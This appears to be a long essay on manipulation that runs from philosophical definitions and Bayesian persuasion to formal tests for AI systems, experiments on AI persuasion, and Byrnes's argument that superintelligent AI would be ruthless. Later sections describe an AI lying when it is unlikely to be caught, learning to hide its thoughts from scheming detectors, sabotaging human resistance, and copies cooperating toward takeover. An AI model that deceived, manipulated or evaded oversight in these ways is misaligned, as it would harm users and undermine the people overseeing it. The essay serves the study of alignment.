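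A weaker version equates manipulation with hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it as influencing people in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily notice. This covers the lie and probably the surgeon's choice of words. But it may also cover the lesson, if the pupil doesn't know why his teacher wanted a bet, and it leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are easy to notice. One reply is that only the intention has to be hidden. The lesson then doesn't count as manipulation, since pupils know that teachers are trying to teach them, but the definition still leaves out nagging by someone who is open about what he wants, as people who nag may be.

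The surgeon might say in her defence that she had to put the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of defence with the example of a man on a packed underground train who can't avoid bumping into people. He uses the chance to bump a rival for a job out of the doors just as they close. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Likewise, the surgeon had to choose some wording, but that doesn't excuse choosing it for its power to frighten.

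*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery account of manipulation as the most influential. On this view, which Robert Noggle put forward in 1996, a manipulator tries to get someone to violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms for beliefs, desires or emotions. The buyer wants the supplier to believe something he thinks is false, so he is manipulating her. The teacher isn't manipulating the pupil, because she thinks his new belief will be true. The surgeon is manipulating the patient if she wants him to feel more fear than she thinks a one-in-ten risk deserves, for example by panicking, but not if she wants his fear to match the risk as she sees it.

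These verdicts seem right, but the account has the awkward consequence that a sincere crank who terrifies his followers isn't manipulating them, because it judges influencers by their own standards. It is also unclear how the account applies to Yudkowsky's paperclip agent. The agent might know which of its statements were false, but it would choose them all for their effect on paperclips, and it need not have any view about what people ought to feel.

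On the third kind of account, a manipulator makes it unpleasant to refuse, without going as far as coercion. This explains nagging and sulking, which needn't involve any trick, but not flattering lies, which involve no pressure. One could say manipulation is either trickery or pressure, and then try to explain what the two have in common. A significant minority of philosophers think there may be no general definition.

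### Kant, Strawson and Habermas

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that we must treat people always as ends and never merely as means. The word "merely" allows for ordinary trade, in which buyers and suppliers use each other to get goods and money. One of Kant's examples of wrongful use is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. The lender can't agree to what the borrower is doing, because he wouldn't lend if he knew.

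This suggests asking whether an influence would still work if the other person knew how it worked. The flattery would not. The surgeon's wording would have much less effect if she added that she had picked it because it sounded worse. The teacher's demonstration would still work if she explained her plan in advance, because the balls would still land together. The test is only a rough definition of manipulation, though. Surprise parties fail it, and the buyer's threat to spread a rumour passes, since the threat works only if the supplier knows about it. A Kantian would have to object to the threat on other grounds.

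In a 1962 lecture, Strawson contrasted two attitudes towards other people. Someone who takes the participant attitude towards you is ready to resent you for a slight and to feel grateful for your help. Someone who takes the objective attitude sees you as something to manage, treat, cure or train. Strawson thought the objective attitude was sometimes acceptable, and that people can adopt it for a while even towards ordinary acquaintances, to escape the strain of involvement or out of curiosity. Parents of young children have to mix the two attitudes, because children only gradually become able to answer for what they do.

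The teacher is in much the same position as a parent. But Strawson's contrast is about attitudes, so we can't use it to sort the three cases by what happens in them. Two teachers might drop the same balls in front of a pupil, one because she wants him to see something for himself and the other because she wants better exam results.

In work published in 1981, Jürgen Habermas contrasted communicative action with strategic action. In communicative action, people try to reach an understanding. A speaker implicitly claims that what she says is true, that it is right for her to say it and that she means it. The listener can challenge any of these claims and ask for reasons. In strategic action, people try to get a result and treat each other's decisions as something to influence.

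Strategic action can be open, like the buyer's final offer, or hidden, when someone only pretends to be seeking an understanding. Habermas classed manipulation as the hidden kind. The flattering lie is a clear example, because it works only if the supplier thinks it is sincere. The surgeon could defend what she said if the patient challenged it, but she might be embarrassed to defend her reason for phrasing it that way.

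### Reasoning with someone you can predict

Even if the teacher has given her lesson so often that she knows almost word for word what the pupil will say, she can be reasoning with him if two conditions hold.

The thing that changes his mind has to bear on whether the belief is true. The ball drop does, because if the heavy ball had landed well ahead of the light one, he would have won his bet and kept his belief. But the supplier's tiredness has no bearing on whether 92 is a good price.

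The teacher also has to be open to correction. Suppose the pupil objects that a feather falls more slowly than a hammer. If she is reasoning with him, she treats this as a point about falling objects and admits that she left out air resistance. She would say whatever got him to drop the objection if she were only steering him.

Neither condition limits how well the teacher can predict the pupil. If he responds to good arguments, an accurate process model of him will include that fact. Strawson doubted that anyone could reason with a person while taking a *wholly* objective attitude towards them, but Dennett pointed out that predicting someone doesn't require such an attitude. The trouble is that the teacher could also use a good model to predict which bad arguments the pupil would accept. Whether she uses them depends on what she wants, and he may not be able to tell from the lesson whether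 she has.

### A judge who makes no mistakes

Someone can be steered by good evidence too. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagined a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants only to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks a wrongful conviction exactly as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then convicts.)

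The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example by choosing which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result, whatever it is. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and that he designed it to get convictions.

If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone, and if his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 defendants in every 100. The investigation that gets him the most convictions points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that each of these 60 defendants has a 50% chance of being guilty and that the other 40 are innocent, so she convicts all 60.

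| Investigation | Guilty convicted (of 30) | Innocent convicted (of 70) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best | 30 | 30 | 70 |

By Bayes' rule, the judge's possible beliefs in guilt after the investigation must average out to her belief before it (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). The prosecutor can't raise that average, but he can choose how her belief varies with the investigation's results. He has no reason to raise it above 50%, because she already convicts at that level. If she is going to acquit, her being certain of innocence does him no harm.

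The general method is to plot the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief μ that the defendant is guilty, then draw the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the plot. The curve's height at her initial belief is the most he can get. Here the payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at μ = 0.5, so the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 0.5 and then stays flat. At μ = 0.3, its height is 0.6.

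The judge gets 70 verdicts right with the prosecutor's investigation, no more than she would without one. The prosecutor is certainly steering her, and he does it with a rational-agent model. Yet he hasn't bypassed her reason, tricked her into a belief that the evidence doesn't support, or pressured her. His plan would even pass the test based on Kant, since the judge knows all about it. He can predict her verdicts because she is perfectly rational, so being rational and being treated as rational don't protect her from being steered.

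She could protect herself by committing to a stricter policy. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90% probable, the prosecutor's best investigation would point to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and an average of 3.3 innocent ones. She would get about 97 verdicts right. Like the supplier's refusal to give in to threats, this policy works only if the other side expects her to stick to it.

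The prosecutor also needs to know the judge's prior probability of guilt. In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, Rosenthal (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't. If the prior were 25% and he ran the investigation that is best for a prior of 30%, a report pointing to guilt would raise the judge's belief only to about 44%, and she would acquit everyone. Unlike this prosecutor, real persuaders can often hide results they don't like.

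### Four formal tests

A programmer who wants an AI system not to manipulate people needs a test that doesn't rely on a sense of fair play. Researchers have considered several such tests, and this table shows which of the three cases each would classify as manipulation.

| Manipulation is influence that... | Frightening statistic | Flattering lie | Planned lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| leads people to choose badly by their own goals | If refusing the operation is wrong for him | If she gets a worse deal | No |
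| changes what they would have wanted had the influencer done nothing | If it changes his plans | If she comes to care about pleasing him | If he falls in love with physics |
| moves them away from what they would conclude on ideal reflection | If he would have chosen the operation | Yes | No |
| aims at a particular conclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The test in the first row comes from Armstrong and Mindermann, who were thinking of software that shows people manipulative adverts and then infers from the sales that they love the products. They say an agent overrides a person's reward function R if it puts the person in a situation where their policy has high regret, judged by R. The supplier's policy has zero regret in a morning meeting, but a regret of 4 in an evening meeting where she accepts 92 instead of 96.

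By this test, the prosecutor overrides the judge, because she gets 30 more verdicts wrong than she would if his investigation revealed the truth. But the test also counts a prosecutor who doesn't investigate at all as overriding her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their definition has no natural zero, so failing to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding them. They also say it doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination. Applying it also requires knowing what the person wants, which can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

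Even an AI system that tries to serve people's goals might have a reason to override them. Suppose a man can score 50 points by his present goals. The system could give him new goals so easy to satisfy that he would score 1,000 by them, but he would then score 45 by the old ones. If the system assigns a 1% chance to the new goals being his true ones, the expected score is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 45 = 54.55 if it changes him and 50 if it leaves him alone.

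The other three tests appear in a review by Byrnes (2026), *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He looked for a definition that would keep working as a goal in a very capable AI, even if the AI had other goals that conflicted with it. He found none, and he suspects that the everyday idea of manipulation assumes that free will has no causes, an assumption that makes less sense the better one can model people.

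In 2024, the AI safety researcher Max Harms proposed the comparison with doing nothing as a stopgap. It penalises an AI for any change it makes to people's values, good or bad, and Harms conceded that this would discourage it even from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what people want. In the comments, Harms replied that the rule concerned only *terminal* values, the things someone wants for their own sake. An AI could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plans, but it shouldn't tell him harrowing stories about pigs to make him care more about pigs.

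Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the problem, but he had no idea how to give brain-like AI, the kind he studies, a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction. Harms's reply helps with the surgeon, whose patient wanted to live all along and changes only his plan, but not with lies. If the buyer's flattery changes only the supplier's beliefs about her own skill, it leaves her terminal values alone, so the AI would need a separate rule about honesty.

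Under the ideal reflection test, counsel moves someone towards what they would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking, and manipulation moves them away from it. Byrnes thought this test worth considering but doubted that there is a definite answer to what someone would conclude. Given unlimited time, a person might go mad or reach a conclusion that nobody would welcome. His main objection was again practical, because he didn't know what training would produce a motive based on this distinction.

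One commenter suggested training a fast, capable system to predict where a slow but trustworthy process of changing one's mind would lead. People already distinguish changes of mind they would trust from those they wouldn't. Many don't want to try heroin, for instance, even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more. Byrnes agreed that this was a helpful way to think about the problem, but still saw no way to build it into the AI he had in mind.

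Another commenter described a proposal from the Alignment Research Center for an AI to consult many of a person's possible future selves instead of one ideal self. Suppose an advert is so persuasive that anyone who sees it will devote their life to paperclips. Those who see it will approve of it afterwards, but the AI would also have to consider the people they would have become without it. Most of those people would be horrified to learn what the advert does, so the AI wouldn't show it. The commenter thought the method might give terrible results for extremely capable minds if the AI consulted only human selves.

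According to the last test, an AI should supply relevant information without aiming at any particular conclusion. Byrnes liked how well this matches ordinary intuitions, but he thought it would make an AI useless for the work he most wants from it, discovering surprising truths and explaining them. Explaining something difficult requires caring whether the listener understands. He wants an AI to notice when people are confused and plan how to clear up the confusion, as the teacher does, which requires choosing words for their effect on what people believe.

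Two commenters try to save the test by permitting some aims. One would let an AI aim for people to understand its evidence and arguments fully, but not for them to accept its conclusion. If they understood and still disagreed, the AI would stop there. The teacher could follow this rule if she were willing to let the pupil keep his belief after he saw the balls fall. The other would let an AI influence people only on questions they had asked about, and in most cases without considering what they might do as a result.

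A third suggestion was to look at how much the outcome depends on the listener. An AI that wants everyone to choose pink ponies will find each person an argument for choosing them. If it is giving counsel instead, people with different values will make different choices. This test works well for matters of taste but not for questions of fact, such as how balls fall, where every pupil should end up with the same belief. It therefore needs some independent way of telling which questions have one right answer. A further comment was that a sincere believer in a conspiracy theory may feel the same as a patient teacher of the truth, since both want only to clear up other people's confusion.

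### Experiments on persuasion by AI

Large experiments have found that most of a machine's persuasive effect comes from something much less personal than studying each listener and working on his particular weaknesses, which is what the argument for steering might lead us to expect.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, most of which were instructed to change the person's mind about a political issue. The participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points compared with a control group. Telling them to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.60 points. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral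 values, were less persuasive than the basic instruction.

Giving the models personal information about the listener added only 0.43 points on average. The researchers tried several methods, including training on people's political views and demographic details, and none added more than a point.

The researchers had more success with a model of people in general. They trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict how much the listener's opinion would change, then used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive, and brought a small one at least level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that their developers had already trained extensively gained only 0.63 points.

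Other evidence on personal targeting is mixed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. But *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes that line of work as showing that GPT-4 with demographic information outperformed human debaters, and such a comparison can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of using GPT-4. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

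Information was important for persuasion, and giving people evidence is part of reasoning with them, but much of the information was wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims.

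Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this explanation against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, but the AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching from the same AI narrowed the gap. The AI did no better than the coached debaters when it had to write about as briefly and slowly as a person, which cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from 37 to about 12.

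Across the groups of people and models, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Listeners were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling they had learned a lot.

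These listeners gave weight to apparent evidence, as a reasonable person does. But their belief depended largely on how much they heard, whereas the pupil's depended on how the balls really fell. A persuader could therefore meet the outward standards of argument without giving people good reasons. The effect also faded among those who answered again five to ten months later, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for AI and from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4 for people.

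Getting people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI conversations to ask people to sign real petitions under their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the proportion who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. Asking them to plan when and how they would act, or leading them from small commitments to larger ones, worked better, though every method had a sizeable effect.

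The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, and increased signing mainly among those who already had. Helping supporters do what they already favour looks harmless if we judge influence by whether it fits people's own goals, but it looks just as manipulative as changing an opponent's mind if we judge it by whether it aims at a particular outcome.

In all these experiments, people were paid to have a conversation on a chosen subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant for everyday tasks. For some voters, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, these voters' views had shifted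 by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

Hidden persuasion can still work once people are discussing the subject, but the assistant had few ways to bring a subject up without arousing suspicion. After five weeks, only a third of those with the secretly instructed assistant had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never saw a mention. In a separate test on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with the assistant and secretly told it to be positive with half of them. That shifted views by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

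## Would a capable mind steer others by default?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI which way to push people. Premise 4 of the argument for steering concerns an AI without such instructions. According to this premise, capability alone would not stop a mind from exploiting profitable ways of changing people's behaviour, such as wearing a supplier down.

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI that would learn and plan somewhat as a brain does, defends a stronger claim. He expects such AI to be ruthless once it far surpasses people, unless someone invents a way to prevent it. By "ruthless" he means it would lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefited it, and wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died.

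### Search and imitation

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), which Byrnes published in February 2026, starts from the point that impressive feats need an explanation. An AI that ran innovative companies for years, or invented new fields of science by itself, would have to find long series of actions that it would almost never hit on by chance.

Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is that the AI has goals and searches for actions that would achieve them. He calls this consequentialism, and an AI that does this is a *consequentialist agent*. Reinforcement learning programs do it by trying actions and coming to favour those that earn reward, and planning programs do it by using a model of the world to compare actions before taking any. The other explanation is imitation, in which the AI learns to predict what a skilled person would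 do and then does it.

Byrnes thinks search is ruthless because it looks for any action that achieves the objective, including actions the programmers would hate. Suppose the buyer hands his negotiations to a program that maximises his expected gain. The program could falsely tell the supplier that her other customer has gone bankrupt. In nine cases out of ten, she would then accept 80.

| What the program could do | Expected gain |
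|---|---|
| Offer 100 in the morning | 120 − 100 = 20 |
| Offer 92 in the evening | 0.8 × (120 − 92) = 22.4 |
| Lie about the other customer, then offer 80 | 0.9 × (120 − 80) = 36 |

The buyer disapproves of lying, so he deducts 100 from the program's score whenever he catches a lie. If he would catch this one one time in five, it is worth 36 − 20 = 16, and the program switches to the evening meeting. But if the program finds a version he would catch only one time in twenty, that version is worth 36 − 5 = 31, and the program lies. Byrnes describes this as turning "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Similarly, a wish for people to be happy can become a plan to drug them.

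Byrnes says that people who built such systems before language models became dominant know this from experience. He doesn't mind ruthless search in a program that plays chess or designs chips, but he worries that nobody knows how to make a much more general agent behave otherwise.

He accepts that imitators aren't ruthless by default, because the people they imitate aren't. He also thinks language models owe nearly all their abilities to imitation, so he isn't making a prediction about today's chatbots. But he doesn't believe imitation can lead to superintelligence. If language models never get there, he thinks another kind of AI will, by using search. Otherwise, he thinks someone will find a way to give language models the full power of search. He expects ruthlessness in both cases.

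When a commenter asked how he knew there were only two explanations, Byrnes admitted that conventional programming can also do impressive things. But he thought that if another approach could plausibly lead to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard about it. This is a reasonable guess, but he didn't prove it.

Another commenter questioned the step from search to ruthlessness. A planning program scores outcomes as its internal model represents them, and in principle it could give high scores to obedience or keeping promises. But a long search also finds plans that score well only because the model is wrong. A program that chose such plans would be bad at everything else too, so the commenter suggested that developers will have to solve this problem anyway, and that the solution might make decent goals easier to install.

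### How far imitation can go

Byrnes imagined sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world, then opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years, to show what he thinks imitation can't do. Humans have passed a similar test, developing science, technology and industry since 30,000 BC without anyone giving them the training data.

Byrnes thinks language models would fail. They would need some way of deciding which new ideas to keep, or their errors would accumulate. He argues that this filter would have to favour ideas that worked, which would reintroduce consequentialism. Over the centuries, this selection would dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

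One commenter replied that people invent things by pursuing results, but their social instincts keep them from being ruthless about it. A good enough imitator might copy both the inventiveness and the restraint. Byrnes doubted that models could learn to invent by imitation. If a language model read the diaries of 1,000 people who had spent a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics, he would expect it to learn category theory and all the usual misconceptions, but not how to make sense of a subject that doesn't exist yet. The commenter was arguing the optimists' side but personally thought developers would probably make such systems ruthless by accident.

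Another commenter thought it more likely than not that developers could keep such a system decent by continuing to train its character as it learned. People interpret new experiences through the values they already hold, which often reinforces those values. Byrnes replied that character training works on current models because, in human writing, people who say they will be honest usually go on to be honest. The further a model drifts from that writing, the less reason he sees to expect the training to work.

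Byrnes named some results that would count against his view. He would "definitely" feel confused if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, with no imitation, and it wasn't ruthless. He would probably feel confused if a model still wasn't ruthless after so much reinforcement learning that its reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language.

### People pursue goals too

Humans are the obvious example of goal-directed minds that aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees that people care about each other's welfare for its own sake. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he imagined an elderly woman snowed in with her dying daughter. She could torture her daughter out of curiosity, go and wash the dishes, or comfort her, and nobody would ever know. He predicted that over 90% of people in the woman's place would comfort the daughter. The commenter he was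 answering thought that parents are a special case, and that incentives do much more than kindness to keep people decent.

Byrnes's explanation is that evolution gave people social instincts, which an AI would lack unless somebody built them in. He thinks they probably can be built in and is trying to work out how, but he doesn't consider humans proof of this, because decency might depend on growing up in a human body, in a human community, at human speed. If he is right about the instincts, people are a counterexample to the claim that a goal-directed mind must be ruthless, but they also support premise 4, because their restraint comes from those instincts rather than from their capability.

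Another commenter thought the instincts were less special than that. Evolution favoured people who seemed to be good allies. People are good at reading each other, so anyone who only pretended to care about friends and exploited them when possible would do badly in the long run. Developers could put AI systems under similar pressure with better tools, since they can watch everything a system does, run experiments on it and look inside it.

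Byrnes replied with an argument called *strategy-stealing*. If falling in love or keeping promises is a good way to get grandchildren, a clever person who wants only lots of grandchildren can notice this and do the same. He should then end up with at least as many as someone with ordinary feelings. Byrnes thinks evolution gave people ordinary feelings anyway because it couldn't build a desire for grandchildren directly into the brain, and because people plan too poorly to pursue such a desire well. He doesn't expect either obstacle to apply to a superintelligence in training.

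He also doubted that pretending is hard. People easily switch between talking about a character in a television series and talking about the actor, so he thought lying drains people emotionally rather than mentally.

Strategy-stealing works only if nobody can see why someone keeps his promises, and Byrnes said he was assuming this. DupocBot would be harder to fool because it reads its opponent's code before deciding whether to cooperate. But Byrnes doesn't expect looking inside AI systems to help much. If developers caught a system scheming and trained a replacement the same way, they would get the same result. If they used a scheming detector in training, they might teach the system to hide its thoughts.

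### When ruthlessness doesn't pay

Even a mind with no scruples may expect to lose more than it gains by exploiting people. Suppose the buyer expects to make ten more deals with the supplier, each worth 20 to him, and she will stop dealing with him if she discovers why he likes evening meetings. The evening meeting gains him 2.4 now but risks the 200 he expects from future deals. If the chance of her finding out is above 2.4/200, or 1.2%, he does better to meet her in the morning.

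A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* extended this idea to a world with many AI systems. If most agents, human and artificial, could recognise the ruthless ones and refused to deal with them, the ruthless ones might do a lot of damage but never gain enough power to take over.

Byrnes expects every superintelligence to be ruthless, so he doesn't think there would be trustworthy ones to form the coalition. He adds that a ruthless AI could still cooperate with its own copies if they all wanted the same state of the world, instead of each wanting things for itself. Unless others could read its mind, a ruthless AI would also behave well whenever that benefited it. The commenter thought AI systems could infer a good deal about how other systems make decisions by observing them.

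A buyer who is honest only because it benefits him is as good for the supplier as any other honest buyer while the benefit lasts. But he loses that reason if he no longer needs her goods or is sure she won't discover a lie. Two AI systems of similar ability might keep each other honest in this way for a long time, whereas people dealing with a far more capable system might soon have little to offer it and little chance of catching its lies. The commenter also thought that a world with many AI agents would probably turn out badly for humans in the long term.

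### Seeing people as part of the machinery

Byrnes makes another argument in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, which applies even to an AI that wants to avoid manipulating anyone. He argues that people ordinarily think a free choice begins with the person who makes it and that nothing earlier explains it. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the press back to Bob's will and conclude that Bob manipulated Ahmed.

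An accurate model of Ahmed would also show what caused his real wishes, including his biology and circumstances. Bob's lie would then be one more cause among many. Byrnes suspects that increasingly competent AIs will see people much as someone balancing a pile of rocks sees the rocks, without asking whether they are getting to express themselves. He concludes that the better one can model a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether one is manipulating them.

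Byrnes considered the possibility that an AI might keep using the everyday idea of free choice anyway, as people do. The moon seems to follow him when he is out at night. That impression is wrong but harmless, and he could still plan lunar trajectories for NASA because he would use physics instead. An AI might likewise keep the everyday idea of free choice but plan with its better model of people, so the idea of manipulation would not influence its plans.

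Humans who learn to influence others don't reassure him either. Most use the skill and call it something nicer, such as inspiration or charismatic leadership. An AI that wanted paperclips, but also wanted to follow social norms and avoid manipulating people, might gradually talk everyone into norms that favoured paperclips while thinking of this as helpful counsel.

Several commenters denied that the idea of manipulation depends on uncaused choices. One described deception without mentioning free will: A tells H something false, H acts on it, and the result serves A's preferences. Another pointed out that control theory clearly defines what it means for a system to aim at something, namely that it keeps pushing some error towards zero, and that we can still ask what caused it to do so. Byrnes agreed that well-defined ideas like this overlap with the everyday ones, but he hadn't found one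 that solved his problem.

The commenters seem to be right about the concept. The teacher who drops two balls is reasoning with her pupil because the balls are good evidence and she would accept a correction. Both can be true even if his choices are caused. Byrnes's worry about motives is harder to answer. An AI's goal of not manipulating people has to compete with its other goals, and the better it can predict people, the more ways it will find to achieve those other goals without quite breaking its rule against manipulation.

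A process model might even be safer in some situations. A commenter on Byrnes's essay about ruthlessness imagined an AI that predicts people from statistics about their past behaviour. It might not anticipate that they could resist effectively, and might give way as soon as they did. An AI that used all its intelligence to work out the most effective thing people could do would be more likely to sabotage their resistance in advance. The commenter was therefore more worried about AI in policing and war, where opponents would force it to think this way, than about AI that writes software.

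### A mind made of many problem-solvers

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied to Byrnes's essay on empowerment by arguing that any very capable mind must already contain some kind of rule against manipulation.

Hard problems break down into smaller ones. A natural design for a general intelligence is therefore a problem-solver that passes parts of a problem to other copies of itself. Each copy could often do its own job better by hacking or manipulating the others into working on it too. But a mind in which this kept happening would never finish anything complicated. Wentworth inferred that a powerful general intelligence must have some way of stopping its parts from manipulating each other. He guessed that different minds would all arrive at much the same solution. He called his argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it doesn't show what the solution is.

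Byrnes gave the example of a man who wants to look nice this evening and has ten minutes to dry his wool sweater. The only quick way is a very hot dryer, which would shrink it. The man doesn't solve this by deleting his wish to look nice. Byrnes thinks this is because no separate part of his mind is working on the drying. He attends to the drying as he might look at one corner of a large painting, with the rest still at the back of his mind.

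Wentworth answered that the drying would be more likely to take over the man's attention and make him neglect his other goals. He said people constantly get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said that people notice their failure later and learn from it. The only lesson he saw for AI was that it should keep its overseer's wishes at the back of its mind and feel bad if it went against them.

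Another commenter thought that even if a mind does only one thing at a time, there was still a need to explain how people distinguish acceptable ways of steering themselves from unacceptable ones. Someone who has to buy food may set a reminder, which steers her own later behaviour, but she won't seriously consider making herself vomit so that she will be hungrier and buy more. One suggestion was that people plan within a limited set of moves. On a trip to the shop, these include turning left at the lights but not brainwashing themselves to care only about the shop.

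If Wentworth is right, there is a sound concept of non-manipulation for an AI to learn, which Byrnes doubted. But a mind that applies this concept to its own parts need not apply it to anyone else. Its parts all serve the same final goal, so they all fail if the mind fails. Similarly, a company can forbid its departments to deceive each other and still deceive its suppliers.

### What "by default" covers

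The claim that every possible capable mind would steer others is almost certainly false. Yudkowsky's essay on the design space of minds argues that, even among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, a claim about all of them has about two to the power of a trillion chances to be wrong, while a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be right. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* likewise calls universal claims about AI much more dubious than claims about at least one AI. Yudkowsky was mainly warning readers not to imagine what they would do in an AI's place, but his warning also counts against assuming that every alien mind would see people as mechanisms to be steered.

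Saying "most minds" instead doesn't help much, because nobody knows how to count minds, and the proportion would matter only if people built AI by choosing designs at random. When the imaginary optimist in Byrnes's essay talks about picking a random mind, Byrnes asks how anyone would do that, since minds "don't just appear out of nowhere".

Byrnes uses "default" to mean what will happen unless someone invents new techniques. The claim is about particular ways of building AI, so evidence about those methods could show it to be wrong. It would also stop being true if Byrnes or anyone else designed a motive that keeps a powerful planner decent.

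Some writers hope to reach a broader conclusion through *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Influence over other people looks like a good candidate because it is useful for almost any purpose. The best-known candidate is power, but Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the leading arguments that AI would seek power for this reason.

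These objections don't refute a weaker claim. Suppose a mind chooses its actions by searching for the ones that best achieve what it wants, and that getting what it wants depends on what other people do. If none of its wants count against any way of influencing them, it will use whichever way it expects to work best. This is nearly true by definition, but it implies that any restraint must come from the mind's wants or its circumstances, such as the chance of getting caught.

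The claim doesn't imply that the best way will be nasty. When programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against students, the generous programs usually earned more than the extortionate ones. The claim also doesn't imply that the AI systems people build will fit the description.

### Signals and arms races

Animals provide evidence about what happens when agents that can influence each other have no reason to be kind. In 1978, the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs defined communication in a way that made manipulation part of it. According to Billings and Blumstein (2019), in *Communication*, Dawkins and Krebs said that a sender communicates when it does something that seems to have evolved to affect the receiver's sense organs, so that the receiver's behaviour changes to the sender's advantage.

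Six years later, Krebs and Dawkins added mind-reading, meaning the prediction of another animal's behaviour from telltale signs. In *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, Noble (1999) gives the example of two dogs. If one bares its teeth, the other can predict an attack and run away. But once dogs respond like this, a dog that is too weak to attack can bare its teeth and scare off its opponent. Being good at prediction therefore makes an animal easier to manipulate. Krebs and Dawkins (1984) write in *Animal signals* that the mind-reader gives the manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system".

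Krebs and Dawkins expected an arms race to follow, which Hurd describes as a contest between almost hypnotic signals and growing "sales resistance" in the animals that receive them. Krebs and Dawkins also recognised that receivers sometimes gain from responding, as when one hunting animal recruits another to bring down large prey. They expected signals in those cases to take as little effort as possible, like "conspiratorial whispers".

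Noble tested these ideas with simple models. In one, a signaller knows whether something valuable such as food is present, and the receiver doesn't. The signaller loses C_S by signalling, and the receiver loses C_R by responding. If there is food, a response brings them benefits of P_S and P_R. Signalling when there is food is therefore worthwhile only if P_S > C_S, and responding is worthwhile only if P_R > C_R. For example, if food is worth 3 to the receiver but responding loses it 4, receivers that ignore the signal will do better, and signallers will then lose C_S without gaining anything.

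In Noble's model, signalling evolved only if it benefited both sides, and wasteful arms races never got started. In a more complex simulation, signals took less effort as the two sides' interests became more clearly aligned.

In these models, receivers that can adapt end influence that harms them on average. People can adapt too, but they wouldn't have the same protection if an AI system found new ways to influence them faster than they learned to resist the old ones.

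### Rivals, partners and clever apes

Predicting others is useful for more than outwitting them. According to the *Machiavellian intelligence* hypothesis, primates evolved large brains because group life rewards those who outmanoeuvre their rivals. The psychologists Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello accepted this for other primates but not for humans. In their view, human societies are cooperative by nature and required a new kind of intelligence, suited to collaboration, communication and teaching.

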